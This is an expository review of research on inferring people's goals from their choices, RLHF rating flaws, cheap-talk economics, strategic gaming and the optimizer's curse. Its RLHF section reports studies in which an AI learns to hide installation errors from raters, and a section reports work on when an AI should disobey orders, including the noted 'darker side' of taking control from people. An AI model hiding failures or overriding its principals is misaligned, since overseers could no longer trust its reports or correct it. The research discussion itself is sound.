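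Each of these explanations is only slightly longer than a description of her behaviour. No explanation can be much shorter than that description, since any complete explanation lets you calculate her behaviour. A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it also has to specify the size of each bias, including why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic explanation is longer but don't prove it.

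For any reasonable programming language, simplicity provably can't distinguish a goal from its opposite. Reversing both the goal and the planner leaves behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program's length. A woman who is good at getting what she wants behaves the same as one who wants the opposite and is terrible at getting it. The two reversals cancel out and leave no trace in the data, as with errors that all the labelers of a dataset share.

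### Telling goals from mistakes

People nevertheless judge one another's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone, and that an AI would need some of them too. For example, assuming that people are usually fairly good at getting what they want rules out the possibility that their goals are the reverse of what their choices suggest.

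Shah and colleagues tested whether an AI could learn people's biases with only a few such assumptions. They simulated people who were overconfident, short-sighted or biased in other ways, and trained a neural network to imitate how they planned. They assumed that a person plans the same way on similar tasks. They also either gave the network some tasks where the person's goal was known or assumed that the person was close to rational. Learning the bias worked better than assuming the wrong one, but the network's inaccuracy outweighed this benefit. A better network might reduce this problem.

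Another approach is to infer people's goals with programs that account for biases psychologists have found. Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30, but when the time comes they take $100 now over $110 tomorrow. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) wrote programs that infer preferences while allowing for such inconsistency and for false beliefs. People who saw the same choices explained them much as the programs did, which suggests that the programs captured some of people's shared assumptions.

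A person's errors can help an AI infer what she wants if it knows how she errs. Someone who chooses perfectly always takes the train if it is better, so her choices don't show how much better it is. A noisy chooser takes it more often the better it is, so an AI that knows her β (how reliably she picks the better option) can estimate the difference from how often she takes it. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found that irrationality sometimes helped and sometimes hindered inference when the AI knew its type. Treating every irrational person as merely noisy harmed inference much more than the irrationality itself did. For example, if a short-sighted person heads for a small reward nearby, an AI using the noisy-choice model would infer that she doesn't much want a larger one further away, when she may not have noticed it.

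Evidence about how someone reached a decision can also help us infer their goal. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards in Bob's hand could beat hers, but he has been betting confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have inferred from his manner that he holds that pair. If we could see whether her decision depended on the cards or on Bob's behaviour, we would know which goal she had. To do this with a human brain, we would first have to know which activity represents the cards and which represents Bob.

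### When to disobey an order

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies what an AI could gain by inferring a person's goals from the orders she gives it. The person knows her goals but sometimes gives the wrong order. The AI learns about her goals only from her orders, and it can disobey them.

Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible system never does worse on average than one that always obeys, provided that its model of the person is correct. This is because always obeying is one of the policies it can choose. It improves on obedience by combining many past orders, so that the person's lapses cancel out.

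The table shows this for the woman who values the train 1 unit more than the taxi. The last column gives the number of past orders needed for a 95% probability that her more common choice is the right one.

| Carefulness (β) | Orders for the train | Average loss from obeying | Past orders needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.475 | about 1,100 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.269 | 11 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.047 | 1 |

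The more careless the person giving orders is, the more the assistant can eventually improve on her orders, but the longer it takes to learn what she wants. Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with ten possible actions. If she is fully rational, the assistant can't improve on her latest order, because every goal that fits all her orders makes that order the best action.

This holds only when the person knows every relevant fact. If the assistant has learned that the train is cancelled and she hasn't, it could help her by disobeying, even if she is perfectly rational.

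A wrong model of the person can turn the gain into a loss. Suppose a second woman never makes a mistake and takes a taxi whenever she has heavy luggage, which happens on 27% of mornings. If her assistant doesn't record luggage, her orders look just like those of the first woman with β = 1. An assistant that books the train every day helps the first woman but makes the second take heavy luggage on the train on 27% of mornings.

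In the simulations, systems that lacked some of the features a person cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than if they had always obeyed. Systems with irrelevant extra features obeyed more often than necessary at first but still approached the maximum gain. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few. They also propose a check in which the AI obeys for a trial period and counts how many orders call for the best action under at least one goal it can represent. If some orders don't, the AI is probably missing a feature and should keep obeying. The check wouldn't help the woman with the luggage, because an order for a taxi makes sense by itself.

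Misjudging how careful someone is (β) can be less serious. If a system only looks for the goal that best explains her orders, a wrong β makes all her preferences look stronger or weaker but doesn't change their ranking. A system that also uses prior beliefs about her goals can go wrong, because it uses β to weigh her orders against those beliefs.

Armstrong and Mindermann point out a "darker side" to the obedience result, which is that the AI that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from her. They acknowledge that their model cannot yet represent the value of self-determination. An AI that left this out would miss something that matters to most people.

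### How much a slightly wrong model matters

Nobody has a perfect model of human choice, and even small errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the goals an AI infers. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. However small a difference we allow between the model and a person's real behaviour, some behaviour within that limit would make the AI infer a badly wrong goal. But their proof assumes that the person departs from the model in exactly the actions that the AI happens to observe, which is unlikely in practice.

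They also proved a more hopeful result:

average squared error in the goal ≤ (2/*c*) × error in the model

The model's error is the gap between its predicted probabilities and the person's real ones, and *c* measures how sharply her choices point to a single goal. Halving the model's error halves the largest possible average error in the inferred goal. This holds only if her probability of choosing an option never falls and then rises as the option becomes more valuable.

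Hong and colleagues had ten people play a game in which they tried to land a spacecraft, and an AI had to infer the position of the landing pad from how they flew. Players often misjudged gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The error in the inferred position fell steadily as the researchers changed the AI's assumed model of the player from a near-perfect pilot to one fitted to the real players.

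Skalse and Abate (2024) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They proved that under the standard models, even a tiny difference in observed behaviour can correspond to a completely different goal. For example, with β = 1, a person who values the train 0.01 more than the taxi picks the train 50.25% of the time, and one who values it 0.01 less picks it 49.75% of the time. They behave almost identically despite ranking the options in opposite order. Choosing the wrong option would matter very little to either of them, but it would matter a great deal to a careless person with a strong preference whose choices were split almost as evenly.

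Skalse and Abate also show that a slightly wrong assumption about how people value the future can be disastrous. Suppose an AI assumes that a person values a dollar tomorrow at 99 cents today. It will expect her to be indifferent to borrowing $9,900 today and repaying $10,000 tomorrow, so it could add any number of such loans to the goals it infers for her without changing the choices it predicts. If she instead values tomorrow's dollar at 98 cents, each loan is worth $100 to her today, and enough of them would outweigh everything she actually cares about.

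The two papers disagree mainly about what an AI can assume. Hong and colleagues assume that one goal fits the data best, which is reasonable when the only unknown is the position of a landing pad. Skalse and Abate allow almost any goal, and object that in most real problems many goals fit equally well. That seems closer to the problem an assistant faces when learning what someone wants from life. But their theorems show only that a good answer isn't guaranteed. An AI that sensibly limited the goals it considered would have no reason to add those loans, and Skalse and Abate accept that such limits might avoid some of their results.

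An AI can also be wrong about which options a person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys a product in flashy packaging because she couldn't properly evaluate the cheaper one. An AI that doesn't account for this will infer that she likes flashy packaging. In the worst case, it can infer from her best available choice that she wants the opposite of what she actually wants.

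### Rating work that people can't fully see

Developers use the noisy-choice model on a large scale when they train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developers train the language model to produce responses that the second model predicts people will prefer. The people comparing responses may see only part of what the language model did.

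Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, showed that such ratings reward what looks good to the rater. Their example is an AI that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose that a failed installation with a visible error is worth −1 to the user, a failure with the error hidden is worth −2, and no attempt is worth 0. When the log shows no message, the rater thinks there is a probability *p* that the AI hid a failure, and otherwise assumes that it didn't try. To the rater, a log without a message is therefore worth

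*p* × (−2) + (1 − *p*) × 0 = −2*p*

Hiding the error looks better to a trusting rater than showing it whenever *p* is below one half, so the rater trains the AI to hide its failures, even though this is worse for the user.

Raters who are too suspicious cause a different problem. If they assume that a log with no output means the AI did nothing, the AI learns to produce long logs that nobody wants to read, to prove that it did the work. Lang and colleagues prove that these are the only two ways to go wrong when what happened fully determines what the rater sees. If RLHF favours a policy that is not truly the best, and would not favour the best one, the favoured policy must make people overrate its work more than the best policy would, or sacrifice real value so that people underrate it less.

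An AI developer who knew what raters believed could only partly correct for those beliefs. Suppose that a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the AI suppressed error messages, and that raters consider the two equally likely. If they value that log at 1, successes with and without suppressed errors might each be worth 1 to them, or one might be worth 9 and the other −7. The developer could not tell these cases apart by collecting more ratings of the same logs, because the values average 1 in both.

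In four toy examples, ordinary RLHF failed every time, but accounting for the rater's limited view led to the best policy in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of these three successes to luck, because the ratings in that example did not fully determine the goal. They also prove that when the ratings do determine the goal, small errors in the beliefs attributed to the rater cause only small errors in the inferred values.

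*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops this approach in theory. In its example, a robot hand stops in front of a ball, and the rater rewards it because they think it has grasped the ball. If the AI's developers know that the rater believed this, they can treat the reward as evidence that people want the ball grasped, rather than the hand placed in front of it. Finding out what raters believed is difficult. Showing some raters everything the AI did would help, but would cost more.

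### What the ratings measure

If 73% of pooled ratings favour response A, every rater may slightly prefer A, or 73% of raters may always prefer A and the rest always prefer B. In the second case, the noisy-choice model with a single β treats the minority's wishes as mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes models that give each rater a separate β, but these still assume that all raters want the same thing. The review also covers models in which preferences themselves differ, and discusses when sparse and conflicting ratings are enough to identify those preferences.

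Asking the same people twice would show whether they disagree because each person's choices vary at random or because their preferences differ. Raters who each pick A 73% of the time, independently on each occasion, would repeat their answer 61% of the time, while raters with firm but different preferences would always repeat it.

Disagreement of either kind can make data look very noisy. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 3.6% of the preferences in the HelpSteer dataset are wrong, compared with 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP. If these errors were random flips, learning from HH-RLHF would take about 21 times as much data as learning from correct labels, and learning from SHP about 500 times as much. But the paper notes that errors are more common on ambiguous prompts, so they are not simply random. Some of the preferences its method flags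 as errors may also be sincere minority views.

Some answers may not reflect a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, cite decades of research in which people answered questions on which they had no opinion, or made one up on the spot. In two RLHF datasets, they found that raters' inconsistency was systematic, so it would not average out. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority judgment of harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The results therefore depend heavily on which raters are included, but this does not show that the remaining raters are right.

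Consistency checks also miss biases that stay the same each time. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes audits for one possible cause of such biases, changes in a rater's condition during the work. If raters tire and favour short answers late in every shift, two ratings from the end of a shift will agree. Showing raters the same pair of answers at the start and end of a shift would reveal the change.

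## Reports from people with a stake in the decision

A borrower who reports his own income may be trying to change the result, unlike a rater who tires late in a shift, because the figure affects whether he gets the loan. Much of what an AI reads comes from people in his position, such as sellers describing their goods. Even an AI that reasons better than a person may not be able to see through their reports, because how much a report reveals depends on what the speaker chooses to say with that listener in mind.

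### Why a cleverer listener doesn't learn more

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies advice from an expert who knows the state but prefers a different action than the listener does. Economists call such advice *cheap talk* when the expert can send any message without penalty and nobody can check it. In the standard example, the state is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The listener wants an action equal to the state, the expert wants one *b* higher, and each loses the squared distance between the action taken and the one they want.

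Suppose a manager has to set a project's budget, in millions of dollars, and only her engineer knows how much the project needs. The engineer wants 0.1 more than that. If the project needs 0.4 and the manager believes whatever he says, he will say 0.5. If she expects this and subtracts 0.1, he will say 0.6. However much she subtracts, he can add the same amount, so she can't rely on an exact figure from him.

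She can rely on a vaguer report. Suppose he says only "small" or "large", where "small" means the project needs less than 0.3. Her best budget is the middle of each range, 0.15 after "small" and 0.65 after "large". If the project needs exactly 0.3, he wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two budgets, so he doesn't mind which he gets. He prefers 0.15 if it needs less and 0.65 if it needs more, so he has no reason to lie.

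A third message would not be believable. For the speaker to be indifferent at each boundary, every range must be 4*b* longer than the one below it, a condition that Moreno de Barreda (2024) derives in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*. With *b* = 0.1, three ranges would have lengths *L*, *L* + 0.4 and *L* + 0.8, which add up to more than 1. Two ranges fit if *L* is 0.3. The average squared error within a range of length *L* is *L*²/12, so the manager's expected squared error is

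0.3 × 0.3²/12 + 0.7 × 0.7²/12 = 0.031

With no report it would be 0.083, and with full information it would be 0. In general, with *n* messages,

expected squared error = 1/(12*n*²) + *b*²(*n*² − 1)/3

where the most messages the listener can believe is the largest whole number *n* for which 2*n*(*n* − 1)*b* is less than 1.

| How much more the speaker wants (*b*) | Believable messages | Listener's expected squared error |
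|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | 1 (no information) | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 |

The formula assumes that the listener draws every correct conclusion, so it has no term for her reasoning ability. A manager who reasons poorly could do worse than 0.031, but a more intelligent one would hear the same two words and have the same Bayes risk.

The engineer also does worse than if he could commit to telling the truth, with an expected loss of 0.041 instead of 0.01. Both of them can do even worse, because there is always an equilibrium (a situation in which neither gains by changing behaviour alone) where he talks at random and she ignores him. Crawford and Sobel show that, under fairly general conditions, both do better on average in the equilibrium with the most messages.

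### Promises, rivals and proof

A listener who can commit to a rule does much better. If the manager promises to pay whatever the engineer asks, he asks for 0.1 too much, and her squared error is 0.01, a third of what careful reasoning achieved. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, prove that the best rule lets the speaker choose any action up to 1 − *b*, here a cap of 0.9. He then gets what he wants whenever the project needs less than 0.8, and 0.9 otherwise:

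0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.0033 = 0.0087

The promise is hard to keep. Once he has asked for 0.5, she knows that the project needs 0.4 and would rather pay that. If he expects her to do that, he will exaggerate again. An AI might be better at keeping the promise if people could inspect its rule and be sure that nobody would change it. But always paying what he asks is a bad policy when their interests differ widely. If he wanted 0.5 more than the project needed, her squared error would be 0.25, three times what it would be if she ignored him.

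An unreliable messenger can slightly improve the listener's decision. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) gives an example in which one message in 126 goes astray and the listener's error falls from 0.0308 to 0.0300. The listener responds to a low report with a slightly higher action because the report may be a mistake. The speaker is then willing to reveal more, because the higher action is closer to what he wants.

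A second speaker can help much more. Suppose two engineers both know what budget the project needs, but one wants 0.1 more than that and the other wants 0.2 more. The manager uses the lower of their two figures. If one engineer tells the truth, the other can't raise the budget by exaggerating and would hurt himself by understating. Both can therefore be honest, and the manager's error is then zero. But if they agree to add 0.1 each, both gain at her expense. Advisers who want to move the decision in opposite directions have less reason to collude.

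This works because each engineer knows the whole answer. *Decentralized Advice* (Feddersen and Gradwohl) shows that when several speakers each hold a separate but related piece of the information, a single listener can learn nothing from them. *Communication with Multiple Senders* (Vespa and Wilson) reports a laboratory test in which listeners usually got only partial information, even where full honesty was an equilibrium. The speakers exaggerated, and listeners differed in how they interpreted the messages.

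Reasoning becomes useful again when speakers can prove what they say. Suppose that sellers' goods range evenly in quality from 0 to 1, and that a seller can show a genuine certificate of quality or stay silent. If buyers assume that silent sellers' goods are of average quality, 0.5, every seller above 0.5 will show the certificate. The average among silent sellers is then 0.25, so sellers above 0.25 show theirs too, and so on until only the very worst stay silent. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) found that people in a laboratory were not suspicious enough of silence, so an AI could improve on their decisions. But if half of all sellers have no certificate, sellers whose certificates show a quality below 0.41 can stay silent too, and no buyer can tell the two groups apart.

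Having evidence of her own can make the listener worse off. In Moreno de Barreda's example, the state is 0, ½ or 1 with equal probability, and the speaker wants an action ⅓ above the state. The listener can learn from him whether the state is 0, and her expected squared error is 0.042. Suppose she also has a test that identifies the true state 70% of the time. When the state is 0, the speaker wants ⅓. Without the test, he tells the truth, because claiming a higher state would lead her to choose ¾, which is further from ⅓ than 0 is. With the test, the same lie would usually lead her to choose ½, which he prefers to 0. She can therefore no longer believe anything he says, and her error with the test alone is 0.071. She would do better to promise not to use this test, though a much more accurate one would make up for the loss of his information.

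### Changing the facts to suit the rule

People can also influence a decision without saying anything false, by changing the facts that the decision rule uses. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children with more books at home do better at school. If a school selected pupils by the number of books at home, parents could fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

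Hardt and colleagues treat this as a game in which the school first publishes its rule and each family then decides whether to change its data. A family changes its data if a place is worth more to it than what it gives up to make the change. The school wants its decisions to be right for the families' original data.

Suppose the children who will do well are those from homes with at least 100 books. Books cost $2 each and a place is worth just over $100 to every family, so a family will buy up to 50 books to get in. A cut-off of 100 therefore admits everyone who started with 50 or more. Raising the cut-off to 150 admits exactly the right children, but families who started with 100 books must buy 50 useless ones.

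A stricter cut-off works here only because every family is willing to buy the same number of books. If some families are rich enough to buy 100 while the rest buy 50, a cut-off of 150 also admits rich families who started with 50. If the school doesn't know which families are rich, it can't tell whether a home with 150 books started with 50 or 100, so the families' responses have raised the Bayes risk.

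Anticipating people's responses can also take a lot of computation. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient way to learn a nearly optimal rule when the cost of a change has a simple form, as it does with books. For costs in general, they prove that finding such a rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless a widely held conjecture is false. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a similar conjecture, there is no efficient way to find even a rule that small changes can't improve. More computing power could therefore help the school find a better rule, but it doesn't help the manager in the cheap-talk example.

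Hardt and colleagues tested their method on data about spam reviews from a Brazilian social network. It outperformed a standard classifier even when spammers did only a little gaming, and even with only a rough estimate of how hard gaming was for them. Keeping the rule secret is less dependable, because people can often work it out from the decisions.

Some responses to a rule are real improvements. A child might read more and become a better pupil, or a borrower might pay off a debt and become less likely to default. Hardt and colleagues judge each decision by the original data, so they would count admitting the child who improved as a mistake. That makes sense if the child only acquired books and left them unread, but not if the child became a better pupil by reading.

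Changing an input counts as improvement if it also changes the outcome, and as gaming if it doesn't. Old records show that children with more books at home get better grades, but not whether giving a family more books would raise a child's grades. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) proves that designing a rule to encourage improvement is at least as hard as working out cause and effect.

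### Paying for honest answers without an answer key

When nobody can check a report, an AI could still reward honesty by comparing different people's reports. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) proposed one such method, *peer prediction*, which pays each person according to how well their report predicts someone else's.

Suppose that 80% of hotels are good. Guests enjoy their stay 90% of the time at a good hotel and 40% of the time at a bad one. A guest who enjoyed her stay should expect another guest of the same hotel to have enjoyed it with probability 85%. After a bad stay, the figure is 60%. Paying guests a fixed sum for agreeing would therefore fail, since even someone who had a bad stay would do best to say "good". Peer prediction turns her report into the matching probability, 85% or 60%, and pays her, in dollars,

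payment = 1 − (probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the other guest says "good" and 0 otherwise.

| Her report | Payment if the other guest says "good" | Payment if the other guest says "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "Good" | $0.98 | $0.28 |
| "Bad" | $0.84 | $0.64 |

If the other guest reports honestly, a guest who had a bad stay expects 0.6 × 0.84 + 0.4 × 0.64 = $0.76 for reporting "bad" and $0.70 for reporting "good". A guest who had a good stay also expects more money for reporting honestly.

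But if every guest always says "good", each gets $0.98, compared with an average of $0.85 when everyone is honest. No guest gains by being the only honest one, and the AI learns nothing about the hotels. Honesty also earns the unhappy guest only about 6 cents more than lying, so if an owner offers her $1 for a good review, she does better by lying unless the scheme multiplies its payments by more than 16.

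*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) describes a scheme that rewards people for agreeing on the same question and subtracts how often they agree when they answer different questions. Guests who say "good" about every hotel then earn nothing. Guests could still earn money by all reporting something easy to see, such as whether the hotel has a smart lobby.

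The *Bayesian truth serum*, which Drazen Prelec introduced in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004), doesn't require the organiser to know these probabilities. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how many others will give each answer. The score for an answer is

ln(actual share giving that answer / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean, and there is a further reward for accurate predictions. At a bad hotel, 60% of guests have a bad stay. They expect 40% of guests to say "bad", while the others expect 15%, so the average prediction is 27%. Saying "bad" therefore earns ln(0.60/0.27) = 0.80. Honesty pays because people who have had an experience tend to expect it to be more common than other people do.

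This method also has uninformative equilibria, but Prelec proved that in a large group, none of them gives people a higher expected score for their answers than honesty does.

People's predictions of each other's answers can sometimes expose a mistake that most of them share. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A Solution to the Single-Question Crowd Wisdom Problem*, use the example of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg expect to be outnumbered, so "no" is more common than people predicted. This works only if some people know the right answer.

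### How language models treat motivated sources

Language models often have to judge sources that aren't paid to be honest. Psychologists call the ability to tell reliable sources from unreliable ones *vigilance*. *Beyond Skepticism* (2026) separates vigilance about what a speaker knows from vigilance about the speaker's motives, which include intentions and incentives to deceive. According to research reviewed in *Under the Influence* (2026), people are good at tracking how accurate a source has been, and they learn to do this as young children.

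Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, gave language models controlled tests from psychology. The models discounted claims from biased sources much as people do, and roughly as a rational listener should. Their judgements of real sponsored adverts were much further from that standard, partly because other details distracted them. Prompts that drew attention to the speaker's intentions and incentives brought the judgements considerably closer, which suggests that the models could reason about motives but didn't always do so without a reminder. The results with adverts are probably the better guide to how an AI shopping assistant would behave.

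Models may also rate people's motives too favorably. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026), models rated a whistleblower's motives. They rated duty and concern for others higher than people did, and self-interest and intent to harm lower. The researchers also used the models' internal activity to estimate how strongly the models represented each motive. The ratings for the two good motives were higher than these estimates. The ratings for the two bad motives matched them, so the models did not represent bad motives more strongly than their ratings indicated. Strengthening the internal signal for a bad motive raised the ratings for both bad motives to the human level.

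People may be too cynical about whistleblowers, so their ratings can't be assumed correct. But if models are as charitable to salespeople as they are to whistleblowers, they will underestimate *b*. In the budget example, believing an engineer who wants 0.1 too much does little harm, but believing one who wants 0.5 too much is far worse than ignoring him.

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 openly available models and found that, when sources conflicted, the models favoured claims from governments and newspapers over claims from individuals and social media. Repeating a less credible source's claim was enough to reverse this preference. Repetition by the same source adds no evidence, and anyone with something to sell can easily repeat a claim.

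## Choosing the best option by noisy estimates

Estimates can mislead even when nobody is trying to influence the decision. Suppose an AI estimates the value of 100 possible investments and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Some estimates are too high by chance and others too low, and the AI is more likely to recommend an investment if its estimate is too high. The recommended investment therefore tends to be worth less than its estimate, even if the 100 estimates are right on average.

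### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. In the simplest case, all the options are worth the same and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The option with the largest error then has the highest estimate. On average, that estimate is too high by 0.85 with three options, 1.5 with ten, 2.5 with 100 and 3.2 with 1,000.

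The effect is weaker when the real differences between options are large compared with the errors in the estimates. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. When the gap between neighbouring options is 1, the true value of the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.54 on average, and the choice is the best option 73% of the time. When the gap is 3, the average shortfall drops to 0.07 and the choice is the best option 98% of the time.

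The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse inflates the estimate of the chosen option but doesn't make the choice worse. If all the estimates are equally reliable, picking the highest is the best anyone could do with the same information. But a company that borrows money based on that estimate may not make enough profit to cover the interest. The related *winner's curse* affects contractors, because the lowest bidder for a job has often underestimated its cost.

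### Shrinking the estimates

Suppose that the true values have mean *μ* and variance *τ*², and that each estimate adds an unrelated error with variance *σ*². The estimates then have variance *τ*² + *σ*², of which only *τ*² comes from real differences. The line that best predicts true values from estimates has a slope equal to their covariance, *τ*², divided by the variance of the estimates. This gives

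corrected estimate = *μ* + *b* × (estimate − *μ*), where *b* = *τ*²/(*τ*² + *σ*²)

Statisticians call this *shrinkage* because it pulls every estimate towards the mean, and pulls unreliable estimates further. If the true values and errors both follow normal distributions, the corrected estimate equals the average true value of options with the same original estimate. It therefore remains right on average even for an option chosen because its estimate was high. Smith and Winkler recommend this approach, which combines each estimate with a prior belief about how much such options are usually worth.

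If true values vary as much as the errors, *b* is one half. With a mean of 0 and both standard deviations equal to 1, the option with the highest estimate out of 100 has an estimated value of about 3.5 and a true value of about 1.8, on average.

When all the estimates are equally noisy, *b* is the same for each, so shrinkage leaves their order unchanged. When some are noisier than others, the order can change. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* imagines ten boxes of gold coins. The first box holds 50 coins and is labeled correctly. The other nine hold 45 each, but for each label someone rolled two 20-sided dice and added the difference between them to the true number. The highest of these labels is 60, so someone who chose the box with the highest label would get 45 coins instead of 50.

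The dice produce errors with a standard deviation of about 8. If someone expects boxes to hold about 45 coins, with a standard deviation of 5, the formula reduces the estimate of 60 to 49, so the box with exactly 50 is the better choice. If they expect a standard deviation of 10 instead, the formula reduces the estimate only to 54, and the noisy box looks better. Another commenter objected that it isn't obvious which prior to use. This is a serious problem because the choice of box here depends on the prior.

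### Searching more options than a person can

An AI can often examine far more options than a person can. The table shows how much it gains by doing so when true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1 and the average option is worth 0.

| Options compared | Winner appears to be worth | Winner is worth | Best option, with perfect estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
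| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

Comparing more options keeps helping, though each tenfold increase adds less than the one before. An AI that compares 1,000 options with these noisy estimates does better than a person who evaluates ten options perfectly. But if the standard deviation of the AI's errors were 3, the option it chose from 1,000 would be worth only 1.0, and the person would do better.

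The curse is stronger when a system keeps only changes that appear to be improvements. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a change that makes an AI worse by one unit, tested with an error whose standard deviation is also one unit. The change passes the test about 16% of the time. When it passes, the test overstates its effect by 1.53 units on average, so the harmful change looks like an improvement of about half a unit. In *SAGE* (2026), an AI repeatedly rewrote prompts, and the selected rewrites together appeared to improve results by 29.4%, but the paper warns that this figure is too optimistic. The measurement noise was larger than the real differences between rewrites, so *b* was below one half.

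Considering more options can also make the choice worse if the prior is wrong. Suppose an AI has compared 100 options as in the table, and then adds 900 of an unfamiliar kind, all worth 0. Its estimates of these have errors with a standard deviation of 2, so the highest estimate will be about 6.4. If the AI wrongly assumes that the unfamiliar options' true values vary as much as its errors, it will shrink that estimate only to 3.2. This is still well above the 1.8 for the best familiar option, so the AI will usually choose an option worth 0.

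The AI could detect this mistake from its estimates. If the true values varied as much as it assumed, the variance of the 900 estimates would be about 8, but it is only about 4, which is what the errors alone would produce. A simple way to estimate *τ*² is to subtract the variance of the errors from the variance of the estimates. This works only if the AI knows how noisy its estimates are and the options are similar enough to share a prior.

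Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, developed a method of this kind for experiments at Meta. It adjusts the shrinkage to each experiment's characteristics, so a wrong prior does less damage. They report that it outperformed existing methods even when its assumptions were substantially wrong, but their evidence comes from simulations and their own company's data. *Valuing Winners* (2026) shows that the best method for estimating the winner's value may not be the best for avoiding a poor choice.

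### When large errors are too common

Under a normal distribution, enormous errors almost never happen. Suppose instead that one estimate in 1,000 contains a blunder, such as a misplaced decimal point, that inflates it far beyond any real difference between options. Suppose also that blunders vary widely in size and are unrelated to an option's true value. Whenever any estimate contains a blunder, the AI then picks the option with the largest one, whose true value averages 0. If the other errors are as before, the chosen option's true value averages 1.1 when the AI compares ten options, 1.6 with 100, 0.8 with 1,000 and almost 0 with 10,000.

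Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version of this result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose that errors are independent of true values and have a heavy tail, sufficiently heavier than the tail of true values. As an AI raises the minimum estimate it will accept, the average true value of the options that pass eventually falls back to the average for all options, because a huge error becomes the most likely cause of a very high estimate. If errors are independent and normal and true values have no upper limit, the average true value of the options that pass rises without limit.

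Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that the law holds only weakly when errors are normally distributed. If errors follow a power law, which has a heavy tail, the measure and the goal can become negatively correlated.

Light tails don't guarantee success if the size of the errors depends on the true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true values have a standard deviation of 1. The AI measures options exactly if their true value is below −1 or above 1, but its estimates of the ordinary options in between have errors with a standard deviation of 2. The estimates are right on average at every true value. Yet an estimate above 4 is more than 500 times as likely to come from an ordinary option as from one worth more than 4. *The Strong, Weak and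 Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives an example, also with errors that depend on the true value, in which a lighter tail makes the true value fall faster. An AI therefore needs information about how its errors are related to the true value, as well as how large they are.

### Over-optimised reward models

Developers of language models encountered this problem in *reward models*, which predict people's ratings in RLHF. The problem can arise even if the raters judge every response correctly, because the reward model can mispredict their ratings. In *best-of-n* sampling, a language model writes *n* responses and the system returns the one with the highest predicted rating.

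Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as *n* grows. To avoid paying for huge numbers of human ratings, they treated the scores of one large reward model as the truth and trained smaller models to predict its preferences. When they selected responses with a smaller model, the true score first rose and then fell, following

true score = *d* × (*α* − *β* × *d*), where *d*² = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

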